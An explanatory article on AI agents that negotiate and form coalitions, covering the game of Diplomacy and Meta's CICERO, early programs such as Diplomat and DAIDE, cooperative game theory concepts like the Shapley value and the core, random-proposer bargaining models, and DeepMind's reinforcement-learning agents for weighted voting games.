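# AI agents that negotiate and form coalitions: reinforcement learning for coalitional bargaining and the CICERO Diplomacy agent

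## Mixed-motive negotiation and the game of Diplomacy

Automated negotiation is a field of artificial intelligence that studies programs, called agents, that bargain with people or one another over who joins a group, how its members divide the gains and what each promises to do. Work on these agents began in the 1980s with hand-written rules and has since moved to machine learning and language models. Much of this work uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and need allies to make much progress, but only one can win outright. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. CICERO, a program from Meta, ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league.

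Three parties are enough to show the problem. Suppose that firms A, B and C want a contract worth €90 million, that none of them can do the work alone and that any two can. A and B might bid together and take €45 million each. Both do better than they would alone, so both want the deal. They disagree about the split, since every extra million for A is a million less for B. Meanwhile C, left with nothing, can offer B €50 million to change sides and still keep €40 million. A's partner is therefore also A's rival, and the firm outside the deal has an influence on its terms. (What share each firm could fairly expect is a further question, and the Shapley value, a measure of how much a party adds on average, is one standard answer.)

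In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so each gains from cooperating but wants a larger share. A coalition is a group that acts together and divides its gains. In a purely cooperative game, such as the card game Hanabi, all the players win or lose together, and their only difficulty is coordination. At the other extreme, chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no offer could benefit both players and they have no reason to negotiate.

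Most of the famous successes of game-playing AI are in two-player zero-sum games such as chess. In the DeepMind paper *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) gave mathematical reasons for this preference, discussed below. They also pointed out that most problems of interest are different, such as negotiating contracts, dealing with clients and planning a route around congestion.

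### How agents learn to play

An agent's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation. Firm A's policy might be to approach B first with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent did, such as its share of the contract. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

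In long games, the reward may come only at the end, hundreds of decisions after the one that mattered. Agents therefore learn a value function, which estimates how well each player will end up from a given position. With a value function, an agent can judge a move by looking one turn ahead. Suppose a move leads to a position worth 30% of the final score if a neighbour stays put and 10% if the neighbour resists, and the neighbour resists half the time. The move is then worth 20%. Anthony and colleagues built their training method on this calculation. Their program sampled a few candidate moves and a few likely replies, averaged the values for each candidate and picked the best one. The result approximates a best response, the policy that earns the most when the other players' policies are fixed.

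An agent usually trains by self-play, in which the other players are copies of itself. Researchers hope the copies settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own policy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each sign with probability one third, and neither can lose on average, whatever the other does.

That guarantee holds for balanced two-player zero-sum games, and it is one reason Anthony and colleagues gave for the field's preference. Another is that the solutions are interchangeable. If such a game has several equilibria, a player can take a policy from any of them and remain safe. This isn't true for the three firms. Suppose each firm secretly names one partner, and two firms that name each other get €45 million each, while any other firm gets nothing. A and B naming each other is an equilibrium, since no firm could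 earn more by switching alone. The same is true of B and C, and of C and A. But if A plays its part in the first equilibrium, B its part in the second and C its part in the third, no two firms name each other and all three earn nothing, even though each followed an equilibrium policy.

The same problem arises between programs and people. Bakhtin and colleagues explained that in games involving cooperation, self-play is not guaranteed to find a policy that works well with human partners, even with unlimited computing power, because copies of a program playing each other may settle on conventions that people do not share.

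### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

Cooperative game theory assumes that something outside the game, such as a court, makes agreements binding, so it can concentrate on which coalitions will form and who gets what. Non-cooperative game theory drops this assumption. Players keep a promise only if they have reason to when the time comes, and an agreement that survives on those terms is called self-enforcing. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls Diplomacy a "non-cooperative" game in this sense. The players cooperate constantly, but nothing outside the game enforces their agreements.

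The usual reason for keeping a promise is the prospect of further business. Suppose that A earns €45 million from each honest joint contract with B, but could cheat once and take €60 million, after which B would never work with A again and A would earn nothing more. If each contract is followed by another with probability p, honesty earns A an average of €45/(1 − p) million in total, which equals €60 million when p is one quarter. If p is lower, A earns more by cheating. If A knows that the current contract is the last, p is zero and A has no financial reason to keep the promise.

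In Diplomacy, all players see one another's orders after each turn, so a player who betrays another may lose help from third parties later. On the final turn, there is no later help to lose. The experiments with CICERO used games that stopped after the game year 1908, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

### The rules of Diplomacy

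Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy, which went on sale in 1959. The players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres, which count as points. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. Each centre maintains one army or fleet, so a player who captures centres can build more units and a player who loses them must disband some. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

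Each turn begins with talks, in which players meet in pairs or small groups, privately if they can, and may say whatever they like. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) sorts most of what they say into discussion of past and coming turns, bargaining over alliances, and exchange of information about third parties, along with some ordinary chat. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), neither these discussions nor written agreements "bind a player to anything he or she may say". Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. After the talks, all the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The game uses no dice, and chance plays no part after the players draw their countries.

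A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. One army attacking another on its own therefore achieves nothing, which forces players to deal with each other. A supporting unit breaks the tie by giving up its own move and adding its strength to another unit, which may belong to a different player.

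Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a deal between Austria and Italy. Austria has an army in Vienna and wants to enter Bohemia. Italy has an army in neighboring Tyrolia. Suppose also that a German army in Bohemia has orders to hold.

| Orders | Attack against defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria moves from Vienna to Bohemia; Italy's army holds | 1 against 1 | Standoff; nobody moves |
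| Austria moves; Italy supports the move from Tyrolia | 2 against 1 | Austria takes Bohemia; the German army must retreat or disband |
| As above, but a second German army attacks Tyrolia from Munich | 1 against 1 | The attack on Tyrolia cuts the support; nobody moves |
| Italy supports the move, but Austria marches to Galicia instead | No attack | The support order fails, and Italy has wasted its army's turn |

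Italy's army stays where it is even if the plan succeeds, so Italy has reason to ask for something in return. In the illustration, it asks for help taking Bulgaria, which has a supply centre, and Austria promises that its army in Serbia will support an Italian move there from Greece. Both players then write their orders at the same time. Austria will get Bohemia if Italy keeps its promise, whether or not Austria keeps its own, and Italy will likewise get Bulgaria if Austria keeps its promise. Each would like to receive the other's help and use its own army for something else.

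Players can also help each other without support orders. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France moves from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, while Germany tries to enter Burgundy from Munich. France would win by two to one, but Italy attacks Marseilles and cuts the support. This leaves France and Germany with equal strength and keeps France out of Burgundy, which Germany could not have done alone.

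### Playing with and without messages

Players call their messages "press", and the full game is called press Diplomacy. In the public-press variant, everybody sees every message. No-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat, has no messages. Most AI research before CICERO used this variant because it removes the problem of language.

Players can communicate even without messages. Paquette and colleagues described how they propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or declare hostility by where they station their own. Where the rules allow impossible orders, players can use those to signal too. For example, a player can show everyone which attack they want by ordering a unit to support it from a province too far away. Such signaling is a skill that is not limited to people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked on CICERO, credits Meta's no-press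 program Diplodocus with strategies that experienced human players would usually avoid.

### Scoring, and why a fixed total leaves room for allies

Many games end without a winner. In the collection of human games that Paquette and colleagues assembled, about 60% ended in a draw, often because the other players had combined to stop a leader. Researchers need a score for such games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes the two most common systems. Draw-size scoring splits the win equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring, which most of the AI experiments use, squares each player's number of centres and divides by the total of all the squares:

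score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

Suppose France finishes with 10 centres, Turkey with 8, Italy with 6, England with 5, Russia with 3, Germany with 2 and Austria with none. The squares of these counts are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which total 238. France scores 100/238, or 42%, although it holds only 29% of the centres. Turkey scores 26.9%, Italy 15.1%, England 10.5%, Russia 3.8% and Germany 1.7%. Under draw-size scoring, each of the six survivors would have scored 16.7%. Because the counts are squared, a larger player has more to gain from one further centre. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%, and *DipLLM* (2025) still uses that figure as its baseline.

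The seven scores always add up to 100%, and for that reason *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* classes Diplomacy as a zero-sum game. It may seem to follow that the players have nothing in common. But the fixed total covers all seven of them, and two players can raise their joint score at the expense of the other five. Let Turkey and Italy combine to take two centres from France:

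| Who takes the two centres | France | Turkey | Italy | Turkey and Italy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the position above) | 42.0% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 42.0% |
| One each | 27.6% | 34.9% | 21.1% | 56.0% |
| Turkey takes both | 26.9% | 42.0% | 15.1% | 57.1% |
| Italy takes both | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 55.7% |

Any of the three attacks raises the allies' joint score by at least about 14 points, but the allies can still disagree about which one to make. If Turkey takes both centres, Italy's score does not change, and Italy has used its turn to replace one dominant neighbour with another. Turkey and Italy are in the same position as the three firms, except that they cannot sign a contract.

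### Why researchers chose the game, and the first programs

Besides its mixed motives, Diplomacy has too many possible moves for a program to simply search through them. Anthony and colleagues estimated that the players have between 10^21 and 10^64 possible combinations of orders in a single turn, while a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. The game also has no dice, which appealed to Paquette and colleagues because players have to rely on each other instead of luck. Online play later supplied training data, and Meta trained CICERO's dialogue on some 40,000 games containing almost 13 million messages. Researchers still use the game to test language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) instructs the models to note, after each round of talks, which moves they have agreed to and whether they intend to make them.

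Attempts to build a computer player are nearly as old as the published game. Loeb, who ran a Diplomacy programming project in the early 1990s, repeated a legend that the first postal game, in 1963, included an automatic player that was eliminated by the game year 1903. The first serious negotiating program was Diplomat, from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Kraus and Lehmann wrote in *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* that, unlike chess programs, it had to choose intermediate goals and then either explain them to possible allies or hide them. Its designers organised it like a government, and the program described in *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) has a prime minister, separate ministries for defence and foreign affairs, an intelligence service and a military headquarters.

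Diplomat negotiated with people in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann (1989) explained how it evaluated offers in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*. If an offer was vague, such as an alliance of England and France against Germany, the program quickly checked whether it could bring any gain. If an offer was detailed, the program worked out complete sets of orders that fitted it, estimated what it and its partner would gain from them, and compared the result with its other options. It also kept estimates of each player's loyalty and appetite for risk, and its designers could give it a more or less loyal "personality".

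Kraus and colleagues tested the program over 100 seasons of play and judged it better than an experienced player and hard to tell from a human, partly because it broke agreements as people do. Across 63 signed agreements, it correctly predicted 92% of the time whether the ally meant to keep the bargain. The test was small, since 100 seasons, at two per game year, make only about six games of the length Meta later used. Kraus and colleagues also did not report how often allies kept their agreements. If allies nearly always did, a program that trusted everybody would have predicted about as well.

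Diplomat and other early programs could play only if a person typed in the moves. In 2002 a group of hobbyists began the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, so that programs could meet each other and human players on a common server. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* defines a negotiating language in levels, from silence at level 0 through peace and alliances (10), proposals for particular orders (20) and linked bargains (30) to accusations of broken promises (80) and explanations (130). Austria's request to Italy would be a level 20 message:

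PRP (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) SUP (AUS AMY VIE) MTO BOH))

The message proposes (PRP) that the players carry out (XDO) an order for the Italian army in Tyrolia to support the Austrian army's move from Vienna to Bohemia. At level 30, Austria could attach its own promise about Bulgaria, and Italy would have to accept or refuse the two together. A proposal becomes an agreement when every recipient accepts it, but the software doesn't force anyone to carry it out.

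Few programs ever used the language. Its designer, David Norman, told Burgess in *Interview with David Norman* that seven of the ten programs written by then could play only without messages, and the other three managed only the two simplest levels of negotiation. None could agree to a draw. Norman said most programmers wanted to master tactics before adding negotiation, while others thought agreements with neighbours should determine the tactics. A third view was that planning and negotiation should inform each other, but Norman considered that "well beyond anything anybody's trying to do at the moment". Researchers also continued to work on the problem, and the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest between bargaining programs, eventually included Diplomacy.

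The first large advance over hand-built programs came in no-press Diplomacy, the version in which players cannot talk to each other. In 2019 Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games, and it beat the rule-based programs by a wide margin. Further training by self-play hardly improved it, and a year later Anthony and colleagues still rated programs far below human players, even at no-press play.

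## Working out what each party can expect from a coalition

Whether a bargaining program has done well depends on the position it started from. A third of the reward is a poor result for a party that every coalition needs, but an excellent one for a party that no coalition needs. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) assessed agents trained at DeepMind using the Shapley value, the most prominent of several measures of a party's position in cooperative game theory.

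The calculation begins with the characteristic function, v, which gives the amount each possible coalition can obtain by itself. For the three firms that want a €90 million contract, v is zero for any firm alone and €90 million for any two firms or all three. The negotiation protocol separately sets out who may propose and who goes first, who must accept, what happens after a refusal, and how long the talks may last.

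In a weighted voting game, each party has a weight, and a coalition succeeds when its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. A successful coalition has a value of 1, and any other has a value of 0. The weights can be seats in a parliament or amounts of a resource that a job requires. Bachrach and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 seats in which two large parties hold 49 each and a small party holds 2. A government needs 50 seats, so no party can govern alone but any two can govern together. The small party therefore belongs to as many successful coalitions as each large party does.

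### The Shapley value

A party's Shapley value is the average value it adds when it joins a coalition, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join. In a voting game, the party that brings the coalition up to the quota is pivotal, and a party's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal. In the parliament, the second party to join is always pivotal. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

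The general formula for party i is:

φ_i(v) = (1/n!) × Σ_π [v(S_π(i) ∪ {i}) − v(S_π(i))]

Here n is the number of parties, n! is the number of orders, π is one of those orders, and S_π(i) is the set of parties that come before i in π. The term in brackets is the amount i adds by joining them.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing what the parties can obtain together that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two parties get the same share if they would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. A party that adds nothing to any coalition, called a null player, gets nothing. If two games with the same parties are combined, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

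A player can have votes and still be a null player. *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) discusses the Council of Ministers of the original European Community, where France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A measure needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries could produce only even totals, so Luxembourg's vote could never turn 11 into 12, and its Shapley value was zero.

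### A game with five parties

Bachrach and colleagues illustrate one of their environments with five parties, referred to here by their weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The quota is 15, and the first successful team earns 7 units. Four pairs can reach the quota: 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9. So can any three parties, since the lightest three add up to 18. The pivotal party is therefore always the second or third to join.

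If a party comes second and completes a winning pair, the remaining three can follow in six orders. If it comes third, after a losing pair, there are two orders for the pair before it and two for the pair after it, which makes four. Counting these cases gives the Shapley values:

| Party | Partners with which it forms a winning pair | Losing pairs it can turn into a winning team | Pivotal orders out of 120 | Shapley value | Share of total weight |
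|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 6+7, 6+8 | 8 | 4/60 (6.7%) | 14.3% |
| 6 | 9 | 5+7, 5+8, 5+9 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 9/60 (15.0%) | 17.1% |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 5+6, 5+8, 5+9, 6+8 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 14/60 (23.3%) | 20.0% |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 5+6, 5+7, 5+9, 6+7 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 14/60 (23.3%) | 22.9% |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | 5+6, 5+7, 5+8, 6+7, 6+8 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 19/60 (31.7%) | 25.7% |

Parties 7 and 8 have equal power because party 8's extra unit of weight never changes whether a team succeeds. Party 5 has less than half the power its weight suggests because it belongs to no winning pair and turns a losing team into a winning one only when it joins parties 6 and 7 or parties 6 and 8.

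Out of the 7 units, the Shapley shares are 0.47, 1.05, 1.63, 1.63 and 2.22. No single deal is likely to look like this, since a team of two or three takes the whole reward and the others get nothing. In the parliament, too, one party gets nothing each time, but if each of the three possible pairs forms equally often and divides the benefits equally, every party averages exactly its Shapley value of 1/3. An experimenter who reports only averages could therefore find that they match the Shapley value exactly, even though no individual outcome comes near it.

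### The core, and why no split is safe

A party with a fair share may still receive a better offer from somebody else. The core is the set of splits that rule this out. A split is in the core if it divides the total that all the parties can obtain together and gives every coalition C at least v(C), the amount C could obtain by itself.

The five-party game has no such split, so its core is empty. Parties 6 and 9 can win the 7 units by themselves, so a split in the core would have to give them at least 7 in total. The same is true of parties 7 and 8. The two pairs have no member in common, so the split would have to give out at least 14 units, and there are only 7.

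In practice, a party outside the deal can always offer one of its members a larger share. Suppose parties 7 and 8 agree that party 7 gets three units and party 8 gets four. Party 9 then offers party 7 four units and keeps three. Party 8, which now has nothing, offers party 9 four units and keeps three. Party 7 then offers party 8 four units and keeps three, which brings them back to the first deal.

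The parliament has an empty core for the same reason. According to *Cooperative Games*, the core of a win-or-lose game gives nothing to any party without a veto, meaning any party the others can win without. If no party has a veto, no party can receive anything, so no split of the reward is in the core. If the quota in the five-party game rose to 27, party 9 would gain a veto, since the other four have only 26. The only split in the core would then give party 9 all 7 units, even though it would still need partners to win, so a stable split can be very different from a fair one.

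The Shapley value is in the core when a game is convex, meaning that a party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves this and proposes using the Shapley value to divide rewards among self-driving cars so that none would gain by leaving the group. The voting game is not convex, because party 9 adds the whole reward when it joins party 6 but nothing when it joins parties 6, 7 and 8.

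The lack of a stable outcome also depends on the rule that only one team can collect the reward. *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games*, by Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings, studies games in which several teams can work on different tasks at once. If two teams could each earn 7 units here, there would be a stable outcome in which parties 6, 7, 8 and 9 each receive 3.5 units and party 5 receives nothing.

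Bachrach and colleagues end the cycle of offers by making the first accepted deal binding. Without a binding deal, no split of the reward can hold a coalition together by itself, so the parties need another reason to refuse a better offer, such as a deadline or a penalty for changing partners.

### Working backwards from the last offer

The Shapley value doesn't account for the protocol that bargainers have to follow. In the Propose-Accept protocol that Bachrach and colleagues designed, each round begins with a proposer chosen uniformly at random. The proposer names a winning team and divides the reward among its members in whole units. If every member accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the game continues to another round with a fixed probability, or else ends with everyone getting nothing.

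They also solved a version with a fixed number of rounds by backward induction, which means solving the last round first and using the result to solve the round before it. In the last round, a party that refuses gets nothing, so every party accepts a single unit. The proposer picks the team with the fewest partners, gives each of them one unit and keeps the rest. If several teams tie for the fewest partners, the proposer is assumed to choose among them with equal probability.

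| Proposer | Cheapest teams | Proposer keeps | What the others can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two other parties | 5 | 1/2 each for 6, 7, 8 and 9 |
| 6 | With 9 | 6 | 1 for 9 |
| 7 | With 8 or 9 | 6 | 1/2 each for 8 and 9 |
| 8 | With 7 or 9 | 6 | 1/2 each for 7 and 9 |
| 9 | With 6, 7 or 8 | 6 | 1/3 each for 6, 7 and 8 |

Each row has a probability of one fifth, so party 9 can expect (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 6)/5 = 1.70 units. The same calculation gives 1.00 for party 5, 1.37 for party 6 and 1.47 each for parties 7 and 8. These expected payoffs vary less than the Shapley shares, which run from 0.47 to 2.22. Party 5 can expect more than twice its Shapley share because it has the same chance as any other party of making the final offer, and whoever makes that offer keeps at least 5 of the 7 units.

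If there is an earlier round, and a refusal in it always leads to the last one, a party will turn down any offer no better than what it expects from waiting. These expectations are between 1.00 and 1.70 units and offers come in whole units, so a proposer must now offer each partner 2 units instead of 1. Party 5, which needs two partners, keeps only 3 units when it proposes, while the others keep 5. The expected payoffs become 0.60, 1.33, 1.53, 1.53 and 2.00, all closer to the Shapley shares.

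With a third round, the result depends on whether party 9 accepts an offer of exactly 2 units, which is what it expects to get by waiting. If it accepts, the payoffs stay the same however many rounds the game has. If it holds out for 3 units, parties 7 and 8 stop inviting it and choose each other. Its expected payoff falls to 1.20 units, while theirs rise to 1.93 each. Party 9 has the most power by Shapley's measure, but it does worse than the two weaker parties because it demands too much.

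In other games the two calculations agree more closely. Bachrach and colleagues worked through one with two parties of weight 0.4, three of weight 0.2 and a quota of 1. With ten rounds, each larger party could expect 31.5% of the reward and each smaller one 12.4%, against Shapley values of 30% and 13.3%. They also found that the two calculations were strongly correlated across the games in their experiments. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable guide to which parties should do better. But a gap of a few percentage points between a party's share and its Shapley value is not in itself evidence of bad bargaining, because it may come from the protocol.

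### Bargaining with random proposers

Economists had studied protocols of this kind for three decades before DeepMind's experiments. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) modelled a legislature whose members divide a benefit under formal rules for proposing and voting. In the simplest case, each of n members has one vote, a randomly chosen member proposes a split, and a majority must approve it. If they reject it, a proposer is again chosen at random.

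Each of the n members can expect 1/n of the total from the next round. If delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, a member will accept δ/n today. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 other votes, so it keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n). If delay doesn't reduce the value (δ = 1), the proposer in a legislature of three keeps two thirds, gives one third to a partner and leaves the third member with nothing. In a legislature of 101, the proposer still keeps just over half.

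When Snyder and colleagues gave the members different voting weights, they found an objection to the Shapley value. It counts every order in which parties could join a coalition equally, whereas a proposer looks for the partners who will accept the least for their votes. If a party with two votes demands more than two parties with one vote each, proposers will choose the two small parties, and the large party will have to accept less. Competition therefore tends to make payoffs proportional to voting weight. Suppose that one party has 3 votes, four parties have 1 each and a majority is 4. The large party is pivotal unless it joins first or last, so its Shapley value is 60%, but its expected payoff from bargaining is only 3/7, or 43%.

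Very small parties are exceptions, because they gain from having the same chance as larger parties of making a proposal. Luxembourg, with a Shapley value of zero, could expect 4.8% in this model. Snyder and colleagues also cite studies of real coalition governments in which parties received cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their seats. In the parliament of 49, 49 and 2, a strictly proportional split would give the small party about 4% of the posts in a two-party government, far less than its Shapley value of one third.

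Possible partners also compete with each other in the five-party game. Suppose the reward is perfectly divisible, the number of rounds is unlimited and delay doesn't reduce the reward. If party 9 asked for more than party 7 or 8, those two would choose each other, as they did in the three-round game. In one equilibrium, parties 6, 7, 8 and 9 all expect the same share, x. Party 6 has fewer possible partners than party 9, but proposers who are indifferent between partners invite it often enough to make up the difference. Party 5 must give x to each of two partners when it proposes, and no one invites it, so it expects (1 − 2x)/5. The five shares add up to 1, so x is 2/9 and party 5 expects 1/9.

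| Party | Shapley value | One round | Two rounds | Unlimited rounds, divisible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| 7 | 23.3% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 23.3% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| 9 | 31.7% | 24.3% | 28.6% | 22.2% |

All the columns describe the same characteristic function, and the last three differ only in the rules for making offers. Depending on the column, party 9 may be the strongest by a wide margin or no stronger than party 6.

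In *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, Okada (1996) applied random proposals to characteristic functions in general and asked when all the parties would join together. As Okada later summarised the result in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, patient parties can agree at once to form the full group and share equally only if no smaller coalition is worth more per member. The five-party game is far from meeting this condition, since the full group earns 1.4 units per member and a winning pair earns 3.5 per member.

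Excluding a party can also waste some of the possible gain. In an example from Okada, any two of three parties can obtain 0.9 and all three together can obtain 1. The proposer keeps 0.6, gives one partner 0.3 and excludes the third party. Each party expects 0.3 on average, but a tenth of the possible gain is lost. A split of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 would be better for all three, but the third party would refuse it because it can expect 0.3 by waiting for the next round. Letting the parties renegotiate afterwards recovers the lost gain, but gives them a reason to form a small coalition first and bargain with the outsider from a stronger position.

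A further difficulty is that a game may have more than one answer. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, writes a party's expected payoff as

v_i = δ_i (p_i S_i + r_i v_i)

Here v_i is party i's payoff and no longer the characteristic function. p_i is the probability that party i becomes the proposer, and S_i is the most it can gain by proposing, after subtracting the price of every coalition member, including itself. r_i is the probability that party i is in the coalition that forms or that bargaining continues. The prices and how often proposers choose each party depend on each other.

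In one of Evdokimov's examples, two parties can produce 1 together, but any team that includes a third, troublesome party produces only 0.4. Each of the other two can expect 0.43, 0.40 or 0.35, depending on how often the troublesome party makes an offer when its turn comes. When it passes more often, the other two keep their chance of a better deal, so they demand more to join it, which makes passing even more attractive. Evdokimov proved that the payoffs are unique if every proposer prefers a deal to passing and the parties are substitutes, meaning that a proposer never drops one partner because another demands more. When those conditions don't hold, an agent whose results don't match one calculated equilibrium may have learned a different one.

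People don't follow the equations closely either. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) reports experiments in which partners refused the small shares that Baron and Ferejohn's theory predicts they will accept, so proposers had much less of an advantage than predicted. The rules still affected the outcome, however. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that when members could amend a proposal before voting on it, the division was more equal and agreement took longer.

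### The cost of an exact answer

Five parties can join a coalition in 120 orders, few enough to count by hand. Twenty parties can join in about 2.4 × 10^18. Counting coalitions is quicker than counting orders, but it still means checking 524,288 coalitions for each of the twenty parties, and each additional party doubles that number. Computing the Shapley value of a weighted voting game is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every such game as the number of parties grows. Researchers often estimate the value from a sample instead.

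Equilibria are even harder to compute. Bachrach and colleagues point out that even a single-round, two-player game is computationally hard to solve when the players' interests are not directly opposed. They found an equilibrium for Propose-Accept only after fixing the number of rounds, and had no equilibrium for their second environment, in which agents move around a grid to form teams. The Shapley value depends only on the characteristic function, so they could use it to judge their agents under both protocols.

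## Training agents to form coalitions

A programmer who writes a negotiating bot by hand has to rewrite it whenever the negotiation rules change. Bachrach and colleagues wanted agents that could learn from experience to negotiate under any protocol. They added a negotiation protocol to a weighted voting game and let several agents learn by playing each other. They then compared the agents with hand-written bots and checked how closely the agents' shares of the reward matched the game's Shapley values. To study another protocol, they only had to change the rules and train new agents.

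They did this with two protocols, Propose-Accept, which chooses proposers at random, and Team Patches. In Team Patches, the agents start in the middle of a 15-by-15 grid that contains several coloured patches. At each step an agent can move, turn or set its demand, the smallest number of units it will accept. All the agents can see one another's weights and demands, but they don't make offers to particular agents. The game ends when the agents on one patch have enough combined weight and their demands total no more than the reward. Each of them receives what it demanded, and the agents elsewhere get nothing. If 100 steps pass without an agreement, all the agents get nothing.

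In one example, five parties have weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Parties 7 and 8 win because they meet on a red patch and demand three and four units, which add up to the reward of seven. Parties 6 and 9 stand together on a blue patch and also have a combined weight of 15, but they demand four units each, one more in total than the reward. Party 5 waits alone on a green patch. If party 6 or party 9 had lowered its demand a step earlier, that pair would have won instead, so each agent has to weigh a larger share against the risk that another team will agree first.

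### How the agents learned

Each agent learned independently, adjusting its policy using only its own observations and rewards and treating the other agents as part of its environment.

For Propose-Accept, Bachrach and colleagues used a method called SARSA(λ). It learns Q(s, a), the reward an agent can expect in total if it takes action a in situation s. The basic update after each step is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

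Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose party 7 values refusing an offer at one unit. It refuses, receives no immediate reward, and then makes a proposal that it values at three units. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, its estimate for refusing rises from 1 to 1.2. The parameter λ controls how much of this correction passes back to earlier actions. Bachrach and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the previous action receives a tenth of the correction and the one before that a hundredth. They used a small neural network to estimate Q because a table of every combination of weights and offers would be too large.

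In Team Patches, the agents also had to interpret an image of the grid. Bachrach and colleagues trained them with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network, the actor, is the agent's policy and another, the critic, is its value function. Actions that bring more reward than the critic estimated become more likely. The agents gathered experience from 16 copies of the game at once, and a method called V-trace corrected for differences between the current policy and the one that produced the experience.

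A "board" consists of five weights and a quota. Bachrach and colleagues set the quota at 15 and drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. With such weights, any three parties can usually reach the quota but no two can, so all five have the same power. The researchers excluded boards with equal power, trained the agents for 500,000 games on 150 of the others, and tested them on 50 unseen boards.

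### Learners against hand-written bots

Bachrach and colleagues wrote bots for Propose-Accept only. The weight-proportional bot picks a random winning team that includes itself and offers each member a share in proportion to its weight. When offered its own proportional share by another party, it accepts half the time, and when offered a tenth of the reward more than that, it accepts 62% of the time. The Shapley-proportional bot does the same with Shapley values instead of weights.

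The researchers compared bots with learners using 200 pairs of groups. One group in each pair had five learners, and the other had four learners and a bot. Each group played 5,000 games on every test board, and the researchers repeated the test with the bot in each of the five positions.

| Player | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Learner, with four other learners | 0.203 |
| Weight-proportional bot, with four learners | 0.178 |
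| Shapley-proportional bot, with four learners | 0.185 |
| Shapley-proportional bot, with four learners that had trained with the other bot | 0.188 |

The learner's average of 0.203 is 14% more than the weight-proportional bot's 0.178, although Bachrach and colleagues report a 10% difference. The 0.203 is slightly too high, because five learners sharing a single reward cannot average more than 0.200. At 0.200, the learner's advantage would be 12%. The learner's lead over each bot was statistically significant and persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate, network size, length of training and λ by 25%.

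The learners might have done well by learning the habits of one particular bot. Bachrach and colleagues write in one place that the learners trained only with each other and played against the bots afterwards, but elsewhere describe training the learners in groups that included bots. The last row of the table suggests that the difference matters little. Facing learners that had trained with a different bot raised the Shapley-proportional bot's share by only 0.003, and the bot still did worse than a learner.

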